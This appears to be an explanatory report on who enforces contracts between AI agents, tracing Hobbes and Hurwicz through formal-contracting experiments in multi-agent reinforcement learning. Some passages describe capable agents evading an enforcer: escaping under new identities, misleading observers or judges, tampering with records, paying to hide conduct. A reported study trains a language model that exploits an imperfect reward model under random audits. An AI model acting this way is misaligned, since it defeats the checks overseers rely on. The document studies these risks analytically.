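# Who Enforces Contracts Between AI Agents? The External Enforcer Assumption in Learned Contracting

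## What holds an agreement between self-interested agents

A contract is an agreement that gives each party some assurance about what the other will do. Among people and firms, much of that assurance comes from outside the agreement. A court can order damages, a bank can hold a deposit, and a regulator can withdraw a licence. An external enforcer is anything outside the parties that imposes an agreement's consequences on them, even if they object.

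Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument for an external enforcer in *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan* (1651). He held that people keep their covenants when a visible power makes them fear punishment for breaking them, and that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, traced the economic model of exchange to a legal and philosophical tradition in which trade would be impossible unless a third party punished stealing and reneging.

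Researchers in artificial intelligence have since borrowed contracts from economics to make software agents cooperate. In many of their experiments, the simulation itself carries out whatever the agents sign, so agents cannot breach, or act against, an agreement they have accepted. The external enforcer assumption is that something will do the same for agents outside the simulation. This assumption matters more as agents start to deal with strangers on their owners' behalf. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that an agent acting for someone has to put that person's interests first, and should cooperate with other agents only where both sides gain.

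### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of the agents in the contracting experiments learn by reinforcement learning, a method that trains a program by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps states to actions, to raise the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. Several agents sharing an environment form a Markov game, in which each agent's reward depends on what all of them do. The agents are self-interested in the narrow sense that training raises only each agent's own total, which includes no term for the other agent's gain or for shame at breaking a promise.

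Self-interested agents do badly in a social dilemma, where each gains by defecting but all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor questions separately (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997). Each can stay silent (cooperate) or testify against the other (defect). *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which introduced formal contracts to this line of research, uses the following payoffs, with the row agent's first in each cell.

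| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If the other agent cooperates, an agent gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If the other defects, it gets −3 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation, and neither agent needs to guess the other's move. Both defect and get −2 each, though they would get −1 each if both cooperated. Welfare, the sum of the agents' rewards, is −4 instead of −2.

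If the two agents talk beforehand and each promises to cooperate, the payoffs in all four cells stay the same. Each agent still gains 1 by defecting, whether or not it believes the other's promise. Economists call this cheap talk. Wyse and colleagues think it is especially weak support for agreements between AI agents, because an operator can start and terminate the agents at will, and they may lack the stable reputation that makes people careful to keep their word.

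People do keep promises in situations that look like this one, because of factors the table leaves out. Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, describes the same game with payoffs in years of prison and lists the exclusions: the players do not care about each other, honour or reputation; no mob boss kills those who testify; and the players have no other means of enforcement. The last exclusion is part of what the original theorists, Flood and Dresher, meant by a "non-cooperative" game, one where the players cannot make binding agreements.

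### A fine of 1.5

Christoffersen and colleagues reintroduce an agreement, a contract under which any agent who defects transfers 1.5 units of reward to the other. A lone defector then gets −1.5 instead of 0, and the lone cooperator, who receives the transfer, gets −1.5 instead of −3. If both defect, the transfers cancel.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
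| **Defect** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating now yields 0.5 more than defecting whichever move the other agent makes, so it is the dominant move. More generally, with a fine of size f, a lone defector gets −f and a lone cooperator gets −3 + f, so cooperation dominates whenever f exceeds 1, the amount an agent gains by defecting in the original game. The fine shifts loss from the cooperator to the defector but leaves total welfare in every cell unchanged (a lone defection still gives the pair −3 in total).

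Selfish agents can decide whether to sign the contract by reasoning backwards. If either rejects it, they play the original game and get −2 each. If both accept, they play the altered game and get −1 each. Both therefore accept out of self-interest.

Policies found by this backward reasoning form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no agent gains by deviating alone at any point the game could reach, including points the agents never in fact reach. A Nash equilibrium requires only that no agent gain by changing its own policy alone, judged from the start of the game. Suppose one agent's policy is to reject every contract, and the other therefore never proposes one. Both get −2, and neither can do better by changing its policy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if the proposal were made and the proposer were ready to sign, the first agent would lose 1 by refusing. Its refusal is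 a threat it would have no reason to carry out, so the equilibrium is not subgame-perfect.

The rule about the 1.5 is what Christoffersen and colleagues call a formal contract, an accepted rule that moves reward between agents depending on what happens but leaves them free to act as they like. A binding contract instead fixes the action itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would remove the option of defecting, which would work because both agents prefer −1 to −2. It fails where cooperation means that one agent does unrewarded work for another's benefit, because no selfish agent will give up its freedom for nothing. A formal contract can transfer reward to that agent in return for the work. Enforcing a binding contract requires control over what the agent does, whereas enforcing a formal contract requires control over something the agent values. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward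 transfer* (2023) favors transfers partly because mandated actions can be harder to specify or enforce.

### Who collects the fine?

In Christoffersen and colleagues' paper, the 1.5 is transferred automatically. Once the agents accept the contract, the environment adds the transfer to their rewards, and the researchers remark that there is no concept of "breaking" a contract in their setting. Without this mechanism, the defector itself would have to hand over the 1.5 after the game had ended. Doing so would lower its reward and bring nothing in return, so a selfish agent would keep the 1.5.

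Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the Nobel prize in economics for mechanism design theory, supplied terms for describing this gap. In his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) divides a player's possible moves into legal ones, which the rules allow, and illegal ones, which the rules forbid but the player can still make. The game's designers want people to play with only legal moves, but people are in the "true game", which includes both kinds.

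Applied to the contract, the distinction adds a third row. An agent can cooperate, defect and pay, or defect and refuse to pay. These are its own payoffs, worked out from the original table:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects and pays | Other defects and refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1 | −1.5 | −3 |
| **Defect and pay** | −1.5 | −2 | −3.5 |
| **Defect and refuse** | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |

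Refusing to pay is best in every column. Two selfish agents who have signed the contract will both defect, keep their money and get −2 each, the same as with no contract. The contract has replaced a promise to cooperate with a promise to pay, and a selfish agent has no more reason to keep the second promise than the first.

Hurwicz used the same point against a common claim in his field, that a Nash equilibrium needs no enforcement because no player gains by deviating from it. He argued that this claim considers only legal moves, and that a player with no profitable legal deviation may still have a profitable illegal one. For example, the equilibrium of the contract game is subgame-perfect, but it no longer holds once refusal to pay becomes possible.

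He also defined successful enforcement, which in its strong version means that every illegal move is worse for the player than some legal one. In the table, this requires a further penalty for refusing to pay. Any penalty above 1 is enough in all three columns and makes cooperation dominant again, but something has to impose this modest penalty.

### The enforcer's five jobs

The phrase "the contract is enforced" covers several tasks, and an arrangement can be good at one and useless at another.

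1. Keep the terms. Somebody must hold a record of what counts as defection and what it costs. Wyse and colleagues point out that an outside authority can step in correctly only if it knows what the agents agreed, and they treat the written contract, which every party can inspect and sign, as the answer.
2. Observe conduct. In the prisoner's dilemma there is one move to see. In a month of delegated work there may be thousands, many of them hidden.
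3. Judge breach. The enforcer has to set the conduct against the terms and decide. Conduct may be observable, in that the other party can see it, without being verifiable, in that a third party can establish it. A cheated partner may know perfectly well what happened and be unable to prove it.
4. Impose the consequence. The 1.5 has to leave the defector's hands, which requires a hold on something that the defector values.
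5. Refrain from abusing the power to do so. An enforcer able to take 1.5 from a defector can also take it from a cooperator, or sell its verdicts.

Legal systems divide these jobs among different people: the parties keep the document, witnesses report, a judge decides, a bailiff collects, and appeal courts and elections keep officials in check. Designers of systems for AI agents divide the work differently. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with one another, lists separate measures for stating acceptable conduct, naming arbitrators and standards of evidence, binding agents to their promises, and tracking past behaviour. It adds that disputes and cancellations run only at human speed. *The Agent Economy* (2026) instead assigns nearly everything to a blockchain program that would serve as agreement, escrow agent and court. It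 argues that nobody can sue a software agent or make it testify, and that an agent that breaches a contract risks little beyond termination. This argument leaves out the people who own the agents, and the paper has a reason to dismiss the alternatives because it proposes blockchain settlement.

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), the enforcer is a checking program that allows an agent's action only after the agent proves that the action respects the contract. This comes close to a binding contract. The checker needs no insight into the agent's reasoning, and its guarantee covers malicious agents too. But a third party that both sides trust runs the checker, so the last job on the list depends on that trust.

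The last job raises an old problem. Hurwicz took his title from the Roman poet Juvenal, who asked who would guard the guards. Guards for the guards would need guards of their own, and so on without end. Hurwicz was less pessimistic than this regress suggests, since many rules do hold in practice. He credited this partly to what he called intervenors, people with both the standing and the inclination to stop misconduct by the guardians below them, and partly to devices that need no guardian at all. His examples of such devices include a strip in a car park that slashes the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit, and a tribal punishment that left the culprit without a boat on an island too far out to swim ashore.

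The list of jobs assumes that the parties can neither escape nor overpower whatever does the enforcing, which depends on the parties as much as on the enforcer. Whether the island is too far from shore to escape, for example, depends on how well the person swims. Escape can be very easy for software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that a record of past conduct is worth little if an agent can return under a new identity. An agent can also overpower an enforcer without force, by misleading whoever observes it or winning over the judge, which disables the enforcer while leaving it in place. Hurwicz's evidence that rules mostly hold comes from human societies, in which the guards and the guarded have roughly equal abilities.

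### Doing without an enforcer

Some agreements hold without a third party to enforce them. In *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, Telser (1987) describes agreements in which the parties themselves judge whether a violation has occurred, and the only remedy is to end the agreement. Each party complies as long as it would gain less by cheating than it would lose in future benefits once the other found out and left. Hurwicz noted that Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner had disputed Hobbes's emphasis on enforcement by a sovereign, stressing instead enforcement by group members on one another.

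Such an agreement divides the five jobs among the parties, but it holds only if they expect to deal with each other again and would lose more from ending the relationship than they would gain by cheating. Telser's remedy, which is to end the relationship, is therefore useless to two agents who meet only once in the prisoner's dilemma. It also does little against a partner that no longer needs the relationship or can take what it wants without one.

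Agents that nobody can outwit or hold to account would strain every arrangement described so far, including the sovereign. It is an open question what could keep the terms, observe, judge and impose the consequence without abusing its own power when the agents are at least as capable as whoever oversees them. Without an answer, two agents that sign the contract with the 1.5 fine again face the payoffs in the three-row table.

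## Formal contracts between reinforcement learners, where breach cannot happen

In the experiments that brought formal contracts into reinforcement learning, an agent cannot defect and then refuse to pay. Christoffersen and colleagues designed a game in which signed transfers happen automatically, proved that rational agents would use them to reach the best collective outcome, and then trained agents to see whether they would find it. The work first appeared as a preprint, *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), followed by a conference paper in 2023. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

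### A game with a signing stage

The construction starts from an ordinary Markov game with n agents. In each state s the agents choose their actions at the same time, and agent i receives a reward Rᵢ(s, a), where a is the list of everyone's actions. A contract, written θ, assigns n further numbers to each state and list of actions, θ₁(s, a) to θₙ(s, a), one per agent. These numbers must add up to zero, so whatever one agent pays, others receive. The researchers fix in advance a contract space Θ, the set of contracts that the agents may propose. They then add a signing stage before play begins:

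1. One designated agent proposes a contract from Θ.
2. Each of the other agents accepts or rejects it. A single rejection voids the proposal.
3. The agents play the original game with all of its original moves. If everybody accepted, agent i receives Rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a) at every step. If anybody refused, it receives Rᵢ(s, a) as before.

For example, in the prisoner's dilemma with the 1.5 fine, θ is −1.5 for a lone defector, +1.5 for its partner, and 0 for both when they make the same move. Because transfers always sum to zero, a contract can raise welfare only by changing which moves the agents choose.

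Christoffersen's 2024 MIT thesis, *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting*, describes this construction as software infrastructure that lets agents commit to a binding change to all their objective functions. This binds agents more tightly than any court can, because a court can take a firm's money without changing the firm's goals, which include getting the money back. The simulated environment changes the quantity that training raises, so an agent under contract has no separate incentive to escape the fine.

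### Why selfish agents choose the best contract

The theorem covers fully observable Markov games, in which every agent sees the whole state. If the contract space is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with the signing stage maximises welfare. This is much stronger than showing that one good equilibrium exists, since selfish agents might still settle in a bad one.

The first of the two ideas in the proof is that a fine can sustain any pattern of behaviour. The contract specifies the joint policy with the highest welfare and requires any agent that departs from it to pay the others. If rewards lie between 0 and some maximum R_max at each step, an agent can collect at most R_max + γR_max + γ²R_max + … = R_max/(1 − γ), so no departure can gain it more than that. A fine of this size therefore removes the incentive to depart in every state, and the theorem allows transfers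 that large.

The proposer also has a reason to offer a contract that leads to cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets −2 if the responder rejects the contract, so the responder will accept any contract that leaves it with at least −2. The proposer can offer one under which a defector pays 1.5 and the responder pays the proposer 1 whatever happens. Both agents then cooperate. The responder ends with −1 − 1 = −2 and the proposer with −1 + 1 = 0, so total welfare is −2, the best the game allows.

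The same reasoning works in general. Let W be the welfare that results from an accepted contract, and let vⱼ be what responder j would get without one. Each responder must receive at least vⱼ, so the proposer's share is at most W minus the sum of the vⱼ. Since the vⱼ do not depend on the proposal, the proposer does best by making W as large as possible and keeping everything above that sum. An equilibrium therefore cannot fall short of the highest possible welfare, because the proposer could gain by switching to the contract that achieves it and giving every responder slightly more than vⱼ.

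The contract is efficient because the proposer maximizes its own reward, and it takes the whole surplus. In the example, the contract raises total welfare by 2, all of which goes to the proposer, leaving the other agent exactly as well off as without a contract. The plain 1.5 fine splits the gain equally only because it includes no side payment. The theorem covers total welfare but not how the agents split it.

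### Teaching agents to sign

A theorem about equilibria does not show whether learning agents will find them. Christoffersen and colleagues tested this in five games, two with a single move and three with many steps.

| Game | The dilemma | What the contract transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting pays more whatever the others do | A fine from each defector to the others |
| Public Goods | A shared pot multiplies contributions, but each agent gets back less than it puts in | Reward from agents that hold back to the others |
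| Harvest | Apples regrow only near other apples, yet each agent gains by picking | A fine for picking where few apples remain |
| Cleanup | Apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, which earns the cleaner nothing | A payment from the others to whoever cleans |
| Emergency Merge | Cars gain by driving on and so hold up an ambulance | A payment to cars that let the ambulance through |

In each game the researchers wrote the form of the contract, and the agents settled only a number in it, such as the size of the fine. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe these contract spaces as hand-crafted and as a balance between generality and tractability. The spaces are far smaller than the theorem's rich space, and having the form written for them gives the agents substantial help. The researchers who wrote the Harvest contract already knew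 that the harm lies in picking where apples are scarce. An agent in an unfamiliar market would have to discover that before it could propose a useful fine.

The experiments used groups of 2, 4 and 8 agents, with five runs of each condition, and compared contracting with three alternatives. In joint training, the learning algorithm raises the welfare of the whole group, which shows roughly what full cooperation can earn. In separate training, each agent learns selfishly with no contract. In gifting, an agent can give some of its reward to another during play. Gifts are unconditional and lower the giver's own reward, so a selfish agent has little reason to make them.

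In plain contracting, the agents learn to propose, accept and play all at once, which makes exploration difficult. Early in training, they play badly under any contract. If two agents sign the contract with the 1.5 fine but both still defect, each gets −2, the same as without a contract, so they don't learn that signing can help. If they then gradually start rejecting the contract, they stop gathering the experience they need to learn its value.

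Contracts need unanimous acceptance, so random responses put them into effect less often in larger groups. If each responder accepts at random half the time, a contract takes effect in 1 of 2 games with two agents, 1 of 8 with four and 1 of 128 with eight.

The researchers' remedy is Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning, or MOCA, which splits training into two phases.

1. The trainer draws a contract at random from Θ and imposes it, with no proposal and no vote. The agents learn to play under it, then under another, until their policies can take any contract in the space as an input. Each contract amounts to a different reward function, and the name comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, where one agent learns to serve many goals.
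2. The trainer freezes these policies and lets the agents learn only to propose and to accept. By now they know how a game under each contract would turn out, so the value of signing is plain from the start.

With MOCA, selfish agents reached higher welfare than selfish agents without contracts in most settings. Contracting did not show the same advantage in two-agent Harvest or the Public Goods game. Harvest may be a mild dilemma for two agents because they can strip an orchard less easily than eight can. Plain contracting also fell short in the larger Cleanup games. This is consistent with unanimous acceptance being harder to reach among more agents, though the experiments do not isolate that cause.

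Five runs per condition is few for deep reinforcement learning, where results can vary widely with the random starting point. For the many-step games, the conference paper gives the training length as 10 million steps in the text but 5 million in a figure caption. Christoffersen's thesis leaves larger groups of agents to future work.

MOCA relies on a single trainer that does not appear in the theorem. In the first phase, this trainer controls all the agents and forces them to act under contracts they have not agreed to. Agents that belong to rival companies have no such trainer. Their policies would also have learned what a contract means elsewhere, perhaps in simulations where no agent ever failed to pay.

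### What the environment supplies

The simulated environment does all five of the enforcer's jobs without using up any reward. It stores the terms as part of the state, observes every move, calculates the transfer with simple arithmetic, and adds the result to the reward. It also has no reward of its own to maximize, so it never takes reward from an agent that has kept the contract. The theorem depends on all five of these services and on several others.

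#### Automatic payment

Without this assumption, the first part of the proof fails, because the agents again face the choices in the three-row table, where refusing to pay is always best.

More capable agents do not weaken the result inside the simulation. The theorem already assumes perfect reasoning, and more capable agents should come closer to what it predicts, because they can only make moves the game allows. In Hurwicz's terms, the simulation contains no illegal moves. Outside the simulation, agents could use their greater ability to find illegal moves, such as tampering with the record of what happened or with the account from which the fine should be paid.

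In the experiments, a fine works because it lowers the reward the agent learns from. A deployed program with a fixed policy receives no reward signal, so a fine changes its behavior only if the program or its owner has a reason to avoid losing money.

#### Large transfers

The bound R_max/(1 − γ) is 100 times the largest reward an agent can earn in one step when γ = 0.99, and 1,000 times when γ = 0.999. This is a worst case. The prisoner's dilemma needs a fine just above 1, and in a long game several small fines may replace one large one. But where a single betrayal can secure all of an agent's future reward, the fine must be as large as that reward.

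If the cap on fines were lower, agents would still be tempted to take the penalized action. In simulation, an agent's reward can fall as far below zero as the contract requires, but an account holding ten dollars can lose only that amount.

#### Detectable deviations

The contract must identify who departed from the agreed policy. If the transfer depended only on whether exactly one of the two prisoners had defected, and not on which one, the contract could only move a fixed amount t from agent 2 to agent 1, where t may be negative. For neither agent to gain by defecting alone, agent 1 needs 0 + t ≤ −1 and agent 2 needs 0 − t ≤ −1. Adding the two conditions gives 0 ≤ −2, so no t works. A further transfer when both cooperate would not help, because it also cancels when the conditions are added.

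Therefore, no zero-sum contract can sustain cooperation here, however large its fines. Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that teams whose members' individual efforts are hidden face this problem in general. One solution is for both agents to pay an outsider whenever either defects. Each would then lose by defecting, regardless of whom the outsider blamed. But the outsider would profit from every failure to cooperate, and so would have a reason to cause them.

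In the journal version, Haupt and colleagues found that richer contract spaces lead to higher welfare even under partial observability, where agents see only part of the state and often cannot tell who did what. If contracts can include side payments, the proposer's greed may again explain this. The proposer keeps any surplus the others do not need in order to sign, so with more contracts to choose from, it can pick one that creates more surplus.

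This result ranks contract spaces but does not guarantee the best possible outcome, which the example with the unidentified defector rules out. Haupt and colleagues conclude that designing a contract space becomes a trade-off between exploration and exploitation, since a larger space contains better contracts but learners need longer to find them. They say this avoids the problem of incentives, but it does so only because the transfers always arrive.

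#### One proposer

Efficiency can fail when agents must bargain over a contract instead of receiving a take-it-or-leave-it offer from a fixed proposer. Suppose both prisoners write contracts simultaneously, and a contract takes effect only if the two texts match. Each writes the 1.5 fine and adds a side payment of 1 to itself. The texts differ, so no contract forms and both get −2. Neither gains by copying the other's text, because it would then cooperate, pay 1 and still end with −2. This outcome is a subgame-perfect equilibrium with a total welfare of −4.

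The proposer must also know what the responders would get without a contract. If it overestimates how badly they need the deal, it asks for too much and they refuse. A rational proposer cannot make this mistake in a fully observable game with known rewards, but agents for rival firms have good reason to hide how badly they need a deal.

#### No exit

Agents sign the contract once, and it then lasts for the whole game. Suppose one agent can clean a river at a cost of 1, the cleaning is worth 3 to another agent, and they agree on a payment of 2, so each gains 1. If the second agent could cancel after the cleaning but before paying, it would keep 3 and leave the cleaner with −1. A cleaner that foresees this would not clean, and both would get 0. Paying in advance would not solve the problem, because the cleaner could take the 2 and cancel.

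Requiring unanimous consent also stops agents from free riding on a contract they refuse to sign. If an agent could stay outside a Cleanup contract while seven others signed, it would eat the apples that their cleaning produced. Under the unanimous rule, its refusal cancels the contract for everyone, so it gains nothing by holding out. Among agents that meet on an open network, nobody can make trade conditional on the consent of everyone affected.

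#### A common currency

The environment treats one unit of reward taken from one agent as equal to one unit given to another. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language-model agents, questions this assumption because transfers of utility between players are often not viable, for instance when one player is emotionally attached to an item that would be worth much less to the other. Money comes closer to a common currency, but only for agents whose owners value it similarly. No fine, however large or prompt, would deter an agent pursuing a goal that money cannot advance.

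### When the payer is the one to trust

Economists more often study contracts between a principal, who wants a task done, and an agent, who does it and whose effort the principal may not see. Ivanov and colleagues brought this model into reinforcement learning. In every state, the principal offers a contract b that lists a payment for each possible outcome, the agent chooses an action, and chance determines the outcome o. The agent receives its own reward for the action plus b(o), and the principal receives its reward for the outcome minus b(o). As in the game with the signing stage, the payment is built into the rewards.

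In one of their examples, an action that costs the agent 0.8 leads to a good outcome with probability 0.9, and a free action does so with probability 0.1. The good outcome is worth 14/9 (about 1.56) to the principal. The agent takes the costly action only if the principal pays at least 1 for the good outcome, because at a payment of 1 both actions earn the agent 0.1 on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.8 = 0.1 × 1). The model assumes that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. By paying 1, the principal earns 0.9 × (14/9 − 1) = 0.5 on average, against 0.16 if it offers nothing and the agent takes the free action.

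If the principal instead decides whether to pay after seeing the outcome, it does better by exactly 1 if it keeps the money. An agent that expects this takes the free action, which leaves the principal with 0.16. The principal is therefore worse off for being able to withhold payment, and would pay someone to take that ability away.

Ivanov and colleagues chose subgame-perfect equilibrium partly because it rules out empty threats, such as a principal threatening to later offer a contract against its own interest. They test whether every future offer is credible, but not whether the promised payment is, because the principal cannot withhold payment in their game.

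Their model requires less of an enforcer in one respect. It follows the economists' convention of limited liability, under which payments to the agent cannot be negative. Nobody has to collect a fine from an agent, so the enforcer only needs to be able to make the principal pay, and a deposit made in advance could ensure that.

The convention also affects how a contract resolves a social dilemma. In an extension to several agents, the principal subsidises cooperation from outside the group and aims to spend as little as possible. Ivanov and colleagues tested this in the Coin Game, where each of two players can profit by picking up coins at the other's expense. They compared their learned payments with a simpler, hand-coded scheme inspired by Christoffersen and colleagues' redistribution of reward. For the same total subsidy, the hand-coded scheme reached significantly lower welfare. Because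 both schemes always deliver their payments, the comparison concerns how well those payments are targeted.

### Since 2024

Later research has relaxed some of these assumptions much more than others, with hidden conduct receiving the most attention. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) keeps the principal's payments tied to results and lets agents reject a contract and receive nothing. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) considers a principal with several agents who can neither observe their actions nor base payment on them. The principal instead promises payments that depend on the outcome, and the model assumes the promise is kept.

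*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) builds on the formal-contracts work with agents that choose to commit themselves, shifting the focus from rewarding good conduct to making it binding. An agent's commitment is useful to a partner only if the agent cannot later go back on it, so this approach needs the same control over actions as any binding contract.

Wyse and colleagues also criticize the earlier contracts as too narrow, because agents only bargain over the parameter of a fixed contract, and an extension to the game Minecraft still worked by changing reward functions. Their own agents are language models that write the terms themselves, as are the agents in *CoopEval*, where each participant first designs and proposes a contract. Agents that draft freely lose the help of a hand-crafted contract space, and somebody must decide what the sentences in a contract mean,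 which the simulated environment never had to do. Other researchers have kept the simple numerical contracts but removed the guarantee that penalties are paid.

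## Agreements backed by penalties that are uncertain or costly

Before the formal-contracts work, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, trained three agents on a game called Gifting. In one version, the agents could sign a contract and then break it, but they lost reward if they did.

### Broken promises in the Gifting game

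Each of the three players starts with five chips of its own color. On its turn, a player gives one of these chips to another player or discards it. Once all these chips are gone, the player who has received the most wins a prize of 1, and tied players share it. A gift only helps a rival, so selfish players always discard, and each gets 1/3. Two players who gave each other a chip would tie and get 1/2 each. But a player that has already received its chip does better by giving nothing back, because it then wins the whole prize. The prize is always 1, so a contract cannot raise total welfare, and two allies can gain only at the third player's expense.

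At every step, each agent can offer a contract that names a partner, the action it wants from that partner and the action it promises in return. Two agents sign a contract by making matching offers. Each then has b steps to do what it promised, and receives a reward of r_c if it fails. Agents can sign another contract once they have kept or broken the current one.

Hughes and colleagues set b = 6 steps and a fine of r_c = −1. If a step is one player's turn, six steps give each player two chances to deliver. The fine is as large as the whole prize and twice the 1/2 that a player gains by turning a two-way tie into an outright win. The cheated partner receives none of the fine.

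An agent can avoid the fine by keeping its promises or by never signing. Early in training, agents act almost at random and break many of their promises, so they learn that signing lowers their reward. They stop making promises before they can play well enough to keep them. Christoffersen and colleagues later found a similar problem, in which agents gave up on contracts before learning how to play under them.

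The remedy in the Gifting experiment is a "trembling hand". At each training step, the mechanism looks for two agents with no current contract, picks a random contract between them, and makes each offer it with a probability of at least p_c = 0.5. If the two agents' offers are independent draws, they sign that contract at least a quarter of the time. p_c therefore controls how often agents sign but has no effect on enforcement, since the penalty for a breach is always 1.

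The agents first learned to discard, and even signed contracts with each other to do so. Later they found contracts for mutual gifts and competed to be one of the two allies, who got 1/2 each while the third player got nothing. They still formed these alliances in test games without the trembling hand, where nothing forced an agent to sign. They gave fewer gifts than agents in another version, where the environment made them carry out the contracts they signed. Hughes and colleagues think this is probably because agents did not always keep contracts they could break.

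This experiment was run once, with one set of values, so it shows that agents can learn to rely on a large and certain fine, but not how small or unreliable the fine could become before the alliances fell apart.

### How likely must the fine be?

The enforcement probability, q, is the chance that a breach is in fact penalized. In the Gifting experiment, q is 1. Suppose that an agent gains g by defecting and faces a fine F that arrives with probability q. Defecting then changes its expected reward by g − qF, so cooperation pays when

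qF > g.

In the prisoner's dilemma with the 1.5 fine, defecting gains an agent 1, so cooperating is better only if 1.5q exceeds 1, which means q must exceed 2/3. This threshold is the same whatever the other agent does. If the other cooperates, the agent gets −1 by cooperating and −1.5q on average by defecting. If the other defects, the agent gets −3 + 1.5q on average by cooperating and −2 by defecting, because the two expected fines cancel when both defect.

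The agents' behavior changes abruptly at q = 2/3. At q = 0.7, the expected fine is 1.05, and two selfish agents cooperate and get −1 each. At q = 0.6, the expected fine is 0.9, and the same agents sign the same contract but defect and get −2 each.

An enforcer has to keep a record of the terms, observe the breach, judge it and collect the fine, and it can fall short even if it is good at each step. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, then q = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, just below the threshold.

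Agents can also lower the enforcement probability q themselves. Suppose q is 0.8, so the expected fine is 1.2 and an agent does better by cooperating. If the agent can give up 0.2 of its reward to hide its conduct and thereby cut q to 0.5, its expected fine falls to 0.75. Defecting and hiding then raises its reward by 1 − 0.2 − 0.75 = 0.05, so the contract no longer deters it. Hiding probably gets easier as agents become more capable, so an enforcement probability measured on today's agents is weak evidence of how well the same enforcer would handle stronger ones.

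### Raising the fine

If q is low, the condition suggests a simple remedy, raising F above g/q. With a gain of 1, the fine must exceed 2 when q is 0.5, 10 when q is 0.1 and 100 when q is 0.01. In Gary Becker's 1968 economic model of crime, punishments with the same expected cost deter equally well, however rare or severe they are. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies this prediction to the training of AI systems by tracing a line along which probability times fine stays constant.

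Catching offenders costs money and announcing a larger fine costs almost nothing, so a private enforcer has a reason to combine heavy fines with little detection. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) proves that a firm that wants to deter cheating as cheaply as possible chooses the heaviest punishment allowed and the least detection. A lighter punishment with more detection can give higher welfare once welfare includes the harm to agents that the firm wrongly accuses.

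Larger penalties cannot always make up for rare detection, even when every accusation is correct. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) finds that the same ratio of gain to detection probability sets the required penalty in insurance, where an agent may misreport its own risk. As detection becomes rarer, that penalty grows without bound, so any fixed penalty eventually becomes too small. The designer must then verify reports better or accept that some of the risk is "not financially bondable".

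An agent can also be judgment-proof, with too little to lose for a penalty to deter it. A fine can take at most what the agent owns, w, so the condition for deterrence becomes q × min(F, w) > g. If the agent owns 1.2 and would gain 1 by defecting, q must exceed 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83, and raising the fine from 1.5 to 1,000 does not lower that threshold. If it owns less than 1, even a certain fine cannot deter it.

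An AI agent can easily end up unable to pay a fine. Its operator can launch it with an empty account, and an agent that controls its own account may be able to move the money out before defecting. If the owner were liable, more money would be available to pay the fine.

### Learning about a fine or reading about it

Becker's model describes an agent that knows q and F and uses them to calculate its best action. Most agents in the contracting experiments instead learn about a fine by paying it, and they can behave differently from Becker's agent under the same terms.

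If defecting gains an agent 1 but carries a 0.01 probability of a fine of 150, the expected fine is 1.5, so a planner given these numbers cooperates. A learner that defects 50 times has a 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% chance of never being fined, in which case defecting has gained it 1 every time. If it is fined, it loses 150 and may change its policy sharply in response to one event. Over many thousands of trials, its average fine per defection would approach 1.5, but training may have settled its habits before then.

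Wang and colleagues tested this effect by training a small language model to raise its score from an imperfect reward model, a program that rates answers. With probability p, an audit replaced this score with one from two stronger reward models and fined the language model F if the original score was too high. The researchers varied p and F while holding the expected fine, p × F, at 1. They then used other language models to judge how often the trained model's answers were better than those it gave before this training.

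| Audit probability | Fine factor | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | none | 0.666 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.672 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.714 |

Across the whole line, the share rose by 0.039 (95% interval 0.016 to 0.065) for each tenfold increase in audit probability. Rare, heavy fines halved the part of the score gain that came from exploiting the reward model, but the answers hardly improved. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to noise, since a few heavily fined answers dominate each training update.

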